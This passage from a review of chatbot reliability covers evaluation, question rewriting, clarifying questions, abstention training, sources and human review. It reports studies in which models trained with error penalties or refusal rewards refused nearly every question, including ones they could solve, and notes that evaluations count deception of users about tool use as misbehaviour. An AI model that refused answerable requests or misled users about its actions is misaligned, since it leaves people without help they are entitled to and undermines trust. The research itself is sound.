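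Most of the large errors seem to have come from differences between the test environment and the real product, such as in how the model's tools behaved, rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can make a test environment more realistic.

This work covers only part of the problem of wrong answers. The 20 categories are forbidden content and misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about tool use, so an unintentional error about a date would not count. The same model graded both the predicted and the real replies. If it consistently missed some kind of misbehaviour, both rates would be too low and the prediction would still look accurate. The test ends after one reply, so it can't show whether the user would have caught the problem.

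OpenAI's separate test of factual accuracy uses conversations in which users had reported an error. It is useful for finding faults, but it leaves out every error that the user didn't notice.

### What privacy leaves out

Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. These exclusions protect users or reflect technical limits, but they change the profile. If people tend to use temporary chats for embarrassing symptoms or legal problems, the sample will contain too few of the questions where an error could do the most harm. Removing personal details may also remove the age or medical history that made an answer wrong.

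Outsiders have much less data. Sap told Ortiz that the danger of wrong health answers in AI Overviews is hard to study without knowing what people type into Google. Researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Williams and colleagues found that predictions based on it were weaker but still informative, so some testing is possible without private records. For small groups of users, such as speakers of a minority dialect, even a company's data may be too sparse. Zhao suggests borrowing some information from larger groups and reporting the extra uncertainty, or giving a range of possible profiles instead of a single one.

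### When the service changes

A reliability claim applies to one version of a service. Developers can change the model, its hidden instructions, the documents it searches or the filters around it, and any of these changes may invalidate the earlier evidence. Users may not notice the change if the chatbot keeps the same name.

Repeated testing makes it more likely that a bad version will pass by luck. A service with a true failure rate of exactly 2.5% has about a 5% chance of passing the test of 119 conversations. If a developer tests 20 versions with this failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is nearly two-thirds. An assessor therefore needs rules that account for earlier attempts.

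*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a lighter safeguard for changes to a product's instructions. After an offline test, the developer sends only 5% to 10% of traffic to the new version, which limits how many people a bad change affects. The developer then monitors it for 24 to 48 hours and goes back to the old version if the results get worse. But the signals monitored include response times, error rates and user feedback, and a fluent wrong answer may not affect any of them, because people who can't tell that it's wrong won't complain. Zhao suggests combining this light monitoring with a full acceptance test after any major change.

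### Agents

Reliability is harder to define for agents, which carry out a series of actions. Zhao proposes treating the whole task as the unit of use and examining the steps as well as the result, since an agent might cancel the wrong flight before booking the right one. Small failure rates also build up. If each of 20 steps has a 1% chance of ruining the task, and the steps are independent, the agent succeeds about 82% of the time.

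An agent's profile must include the state of its surroundings, such as its available tools and permissions, which can change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found tool use to be a central difficulty. An unreleased model can't repeat real actions as a test, so they experimented with simulated tools, with promising results in complex tasks. A low average failure rate can also hide a rare disaster, so Rabanser and colleagues score the safety of agents separately. Zhao leaves a full reliability framework for agents to future research.

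### The case against

One objection is that the operational profile changes too quickly to measure. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next, though changes to the system's instructions may explain some of this. News events have a similar effect on searches. On the day of the Artemis II Moon launch in April 2026, 32.1% of the trending searches that Xu and colleagues ran produced an AI Overview, more than twice the usual rate. People may also ask a better model harder questions, so its failure rate could stay the same even as the model improves.

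Another objection is that failure is partly a matter of opinion. Two customers can disagree about whether a blunt reply is rude or efficient, and both may be right about what they need. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* measures how reliable a chatbot's output seems to people. On a scale from −1 to +1, its 193 participants rated factual accuracy at 0.34 on average, the ease of checking sources at 0.18 and freedom from deceptive presentation at 0.09. Nobody has yet compared these ratings with error rates, so a company could meet a strict limit on wrong answers and still have customers who find the service unreliable, or the reverse.

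Even on objective tasks, researchers must choose how to count success. When Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 one attempt at each of 257 programming problems, it solved 47.1%. When they counted a problem as solved if any of three attempts worked, it solved 49.4%. The gap is small here, but the same choice made a very large difference in the data on missing referents.

The most serious weakness is that nobody has shown the full method works. Zhao describes it as a research agenda, and the billing example contains no real data. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no usage data either, so they based their profile on the sizes of the test sets. They also ran simulations in which they knew the true reliability. Using the true profile made the estimates more accurate with small samples, but with large samples three of the four methods they compared did worst when given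 the true profile, though chance may explain this. Some of HIP-LLM's published medians also lie outside their own 90% intervals, which is impossible, so the table must contain an error.

These objections count more against a precise figure than against the approach as a whole. A benchmark score also depends on a mix of questions and a definition of failure, but the people who report it seldom state either as an assumption about use. An assessor who knows only that yes-or-no questions make up between 40% and 60% of a user's requests can still calculate from GPT-4o's published scores that its accuracy for that user should be between 69% and 77%. If there is too little data even for that, Zhao advises reporting that the evidence doesn't support the claim.

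## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

A remedy can change the question, the way the model answers, or what happens to the answer afterwards. Almost every remedy has a drawback, usually more time, more expense or fewer correct answers.

### Rewriting the question

If vague wording causes errors, a program could rewrite the question before it reaches the model. Majurski and Matuszek (2026), in *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context*, tested this on 19 models, including GPT-5. They gave a rewriting model each test question together with "answer-free context", a background passage from which another model had removed the answer. The tested models received only the rewritten question, and their accuracy rose by an average of 13 percentage points. On a set of hard chemistry and biology questions, GPT-5-mini went from 14% to 37%.

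However, the rewriting model was also given the correct answer. Its instructions forbade it to reveal the answer, and a judge model discarded rewrites that seemed to do so, but some rewrites probably still contained hints. For example, a question about what kind of lasers use zinc sulfide crystals was rewritten to ask which part of the electromagnetic spectrum those lasers operate in. The background passage mentions lasers but not the spectrum, so the rewriting model probably used the answer to interpret "kind".

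In ordinary use, nobody has the answer in advance, and suitable background is also hard to get. The background passages came with the test questions or from experts who looked up sources for those questions. A product could search for background, but a vague question may return pages on the wrong topic. The 13 points are therefore best read as an upper limit, like the gains in the rewriting study by Huang and colleagues.

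The gain from rewriting disappeared when one model rewrote and answered the question in a single pass. Majurski and Matuszek conclude that the two tasks interfere with each other. Separate rewriting may also have worked because the rewriter knew the answer, which a model taking the test presumably did not. It needs an extra model call, and Majurski and Matuszek did not measure the cost of that call.

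Rewriting can also change what a request means. In a December 2023 experiment, 1,893 people tried to reproduce a picture with an image generator (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024, *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*). DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2, but the improvement was 58% smaller when GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts without showing them. The experiment tested images rather than factual answers, and GPT-4 is an old model. Still, a chatbot that rewrites questions out of sight could easily answer one the user never asked. Showing the new wording would let the user object.

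### Does it help to "prompt better"?

The experiment with pictures gives some support to the common advice to write better prompts. About half of DALL-E 3's advantage came from people changing how they wrote for it, and people of all skill levels did this by trial and error. But they could compare each result with the target image. Someone who asks about a medicine usually has no correct answer to compare with, so they can't use trial and error to find out which prompt worked.

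Templates are a limited remedy. In *User Intent Recognition and Satisfaction with Large Language Models* (2024), people had three templates for rewording a request, and only 47% to 55% used wording from the right one. The template for factual questions asked for accuracy and references, which doesn't supply details missing from the request. Training seems to change how people write requests. In *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025), novices wrote more organised and precise requests after a short course.

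An organised request can still lack the decisive fact. A patient may not mention that a headache came on suddenly if they don't know that this matters. Advice on writing prompts should help most with details that people know but don't think to type, such as the year or the country. It also seems sensible to leave out one's own guess and not to demand a very short answer, but the experiments that support this altered the prompts directly and did not test whether advice changes what people write.

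### Teaching models to ask

If users can't tell what information is missing, the model has to ask for it. Simply instructing GPT-5.4 to do so made it ask far too many questions. Dutta and colleagues therefore used an AI coding tool to find recurring mistakes in 600 conversations and write a better instruction. On ambiguous factual questions, the new instruction raised the share of conversations without wrong assumptions or poor questions from 32% to only 39%, even though some of the 600 conversations came from the same set of questions. Accuracy barely changed.

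The wording of an instruction about asking questions mostly determines which mistake a model makes. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), data-analysis agents told to ask freely asked about tasks that were clear, often about style. When told to ask sparingly, they silently chose an interpretation of unclear tasks.

Training a model to ask for missing details can achieve more. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) removed key details from test questions and trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, to ask a simulated user for them. During training, the model lost 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for a question that missed the point. It earned 0.8 for asking about some of the missing details and 1 for asking about all of them. Its accuracy on 400 incomplete questions rose from 33% to 62%, compared with 57% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the share of conversations with a needless question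 also rose, from 0.3% to 3.0%.

The side effects were larger on a different set of tasks, where the original model answered every clear request directly but the trained one did so only 62.5% of the time. All the published figures for this measure are multiples of one-eighth, so there may have been only eight clear tasks. A second version, trained to challenge false claims, asked needless questions in 46% of conversations about such claims. The same judge model played the user, scored the training and graded the test, which may have inflated the results.

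There is also evidence from real users. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant on simulated users, some of whom ran out of patience. In a preregistered study, 76 people then used it to recreate reference images. They got closer matches, with fewer questions and in less time, than with the untrained assistant, so good questions can save more time than they take. But the participants could see the image they were describing, so they could answer almost any question.

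Many reasonable clarifying questions get no useful reply. In *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), about two-thirds of single questions asked before a web search produced nothing usable, because the simulated user had no preference about what was asked. Questions about location failed 75% to 87% of the time, yet half of Gemini's questions were about location. Even useful questions may bring modest gains. In *If Only My CGM Could Speak* (2026), one round of clarification raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores on ambiguous questions about blood glucose data by about 4 to 5 points.

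### Questions can make users less careful

People may check an answer less carefully after the assistant has asked them something. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, each with three firm requirements. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone received one sound answer and two that each broke a requirement. For example, an answer might suggest a lock that users could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week.

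| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Sound answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied, but their general trust in the assistant did not change. When an answer had a fault, they accepted it 60% of the time if the fault was on a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% of the time if it was elsewhere. The questions also made the answers more personal, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a tailored answer.

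Clarification can still be worthwhile, but on these figures it has to cut the number of faulty answers by more than a quarter for people to accept fewer of them overall (0.39/0.52 = 0.75). Zhao and colleagues' training cut errors by about 42%, though on very different tasks.

### Stating the assumption

A model can also answer immediately and say how it understood the question. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), researchers trained a model to list up to five interpretations of a request, each with its own answer. For one history question, the answers were "Greater Moravia", "The early Polish state" and "The Holy Roman Empire", and without the interpretations the user could not have known which to choose.

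This gives the user more to read but doesn't add a turn to the conversation, and it works well for questions with two or three likely meanings. It works less well for a medical complaint, where there are too many possible circumstances to list. It also depends on the model noticing the ambiguity and on the user reading the label as well as the answer. We don't yet know whether users read the label.

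### Teaching models to abstain

Sometimes a question is clear, but the model lacks the information to answer it. The simplest remedy is to tell the model to abstain. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain when evidence was lacking stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from giving any unsupported answers in the test. Both also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

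Penalizing wrong answers during training can make a model refuse almost every question. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model that was right on about 70% of mathematics problems earned 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". With a penalty of about 3 points per error, it still answered 94% of the problems, because its accuracy improved until answering raised its expected score. With a penalty between 9 and 10 points, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight earlier attempts. Even at that penalty, answering raises the expected score if the model is right more than about nine times in ten, so it had learned to refuse regardless of its chance of being right. Rewarding refusals can have the same effect. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a reward of 0.05 for refusing led a search agent to refuse 99.9% of the time.

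It may be better to let a separate program decide when to withhold an answer. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared such a program to a model trained to abstain, with both answering the same share of questions. The program withheld answers whose meaning varied between attempts, and 84.6% of those were wrong, compared with 84.3% for the trained model. The trained model still made fewer errors overall, but mainly because training had also improved its answers.

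Zhang and colleagues trained models only for accuracy and used a separate confidence check to withhold doubtful answers. The error rate among the remaining answers was, on average, 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than with three methods of training models to abstain. The advantage over the best of the three was small, and the tests covered only short factual questions and open models. But an operator can adjust a separate check without retraining the model, for instance by making it stricter for medicine than for trivia.

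Current commercial models differ widely in how often they abstain. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight of them 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research, with abstaining as one of the options. When the correct answer was on the list, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, while ChatGPT Astra, which had the highest overall score, abstained 63% of the time. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues call this false abstention, which is a little harsh, since a model that doesn't know the answer is right to decline. More worryingly, removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, so the models seldom detected that every option was wrong.

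A refusal is more useful if it includes a next step for the user. The small model in *Abstain-R1* (2026) learned to follow a refusal with an explanation of what was missing, and it kept its performance on questions it could answer.

### When is it worth withholding an answer?

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. A rule withholds 25 of the answers, 12 of which are wrong. Of the remaining 75, 8 are wrong, so selective risk (the error rate among the answers given) falls from 20% to 8/75, or 10.7%. However, the rule also withholds 13 correct answers.

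Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a withheld answer scores 0, and an error loses L points. Answering everything then scores 80 − 20L, and using the rule scores 67 − 8L. The rule scores higher when an error loses more than about 1.08 points.

| Cost of an error (L) | Answer everything | Withhold 25 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 63 |
| 1 | 60 | 59 |
| 3 | 20 | 43 |
| 10 | −120 | −13 |

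The rule isn't worth having for a quiz, where a wrong answer does little harm, but it probably is for a tax question. In the last row, the rule helps a great deal, but the service still does more harm than good, so it would be better not to offer it.

How well the rule picks out errors matters as much as the penalty for an error. Withholding 25 answers at random would catch about 5 errors and lose 20 correct answers, so it would be worthwhile only if the penalty for an error were more than 4 points. A withheld answer may also deserve a penalty, since the user has to look elsewhere. If that penalty is 0.2 points, the rule's break-even penalty for an error rises from 1.08 to 1.5 points.

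The interruptions from clarifying questions must also be weighed against the errors those questions prevent. In searches of cancer-genetics data, the system in *CLARA* (2026) caught every ambiguity that would have changed the result, but it interrupted 13 queries unnecessarily. A rival system interrupted far less often but missed one such ambiguity. CLARA is the better choice if an unnoticed error does more harm than the extra interruptions, which may well be the case in cancer research.

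### Sources, search and second checks

Safeguards around the answer help only if they change what people do with it, but some mainly raise or lower trust. The table draws on earlier experiments that Zheng and colleagues summarise and on the hedging studies by Steyvers, Kim and their colleagues.

| Safeguard | Effect on reliance | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | People accept more answers, right and wrong | No better |
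| Links to sources | People reject more wrong answers, but are less inclined to ask follow-up questions | Better |
| First-person hedges placed at random | People agree with the AI less | Better when half the answers were wrong |
| Hedges matched to the model's confidence | People judge answers more accurately | Their own answers did not improve |
| Prompts to think the answer through | People rely less on wrong answers, but like the system less | Better |

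Designers who choose features by user ratings would tend to drop the last of these, although it helps. Sources help only if people open them and can find the mistake by reading them. In the experiment on clarifying questions, people opened at least one source for fewer than half of the answers. Every source was accurate, and the faults were in how well the answers met the user's requirements, so people could have found them only by rereading those requirements.

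Search gives the model sources too. In Majurski and Matuszek's tests, a passage containing the answer greatly improved accuracy, but background without the answer did not consistently improve it. Search therefore helps most with clear questions whose answers someone has published. Su and Cardie found that it can also make a model less likely to ask for clarification.

A simple way to check an answer is to have the same model answer the question again. In the tests by Kalai and colleagues, withholding answers when two attempts disagreed removed many errors but also some correct answers. This check at least doubles the computation required, and it can't catch an error that the model repeats. If an invented court case appears in both attempts, only an outside source such as court records will expose it.

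### High-stakes services

Where errors have serious consequences, a service can pass doubtful cases to a person. In the worked example, a person who reviewed the 25 withheld answers would find 12 errors, about one for every two checks. Reviewing all 100 answers would take five checks for each error found. But a reviewer who saw only the withheld answers would miss the eight errors that the rule didn't catch. Reviewers can also be too trusting, as the prosecutor's superior was in approving a decision that cited an invented case.

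A clinician who takes over from an AI model needs to know what the patient has already said. When Hua and colleagues instructed three models to ask before advising, 10 of 12 medical conversations included a summary that the patient could read to a clinician, compared with none without the instruction. The researchers did not rate how useful the summaries were, and a summary can only contain what the model found out. Hua and colleagues also tested a simulated patient who revealed facts only when asked. In conversations about vomiting, diabetes came up early in one of three without the instruction and in none of three with it.

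A service also needs a model that can use the facts it collects. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) tested questioning patients and judging urgency separately, using simulated triage conversations built from 4,041 real emergency visits. Models that questioned patients well did not always judge urgency well.

Limits on use don't rely on the model's judgement. A billing assistant that has no permission to change accounts can't change the wrong one. A fixed rule that shows a crisis line whenever someone mentions suicidal thoughts would still have shown it in all the cases where normal laboratory results made ChatGPT Health's banner disappear. Such rules ignore context, so they will sometimes interrupt a student writing an essay about suicide.

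Monitoring after release has the weakest evidence. OpenAI's comparisons show that a developer can detect changes in how often a model misbehaves, but not that detection prevented any harm. Users don't report errors they don't notice, so someone also has to check a random sample of conversations, which must be large if failures are rare.
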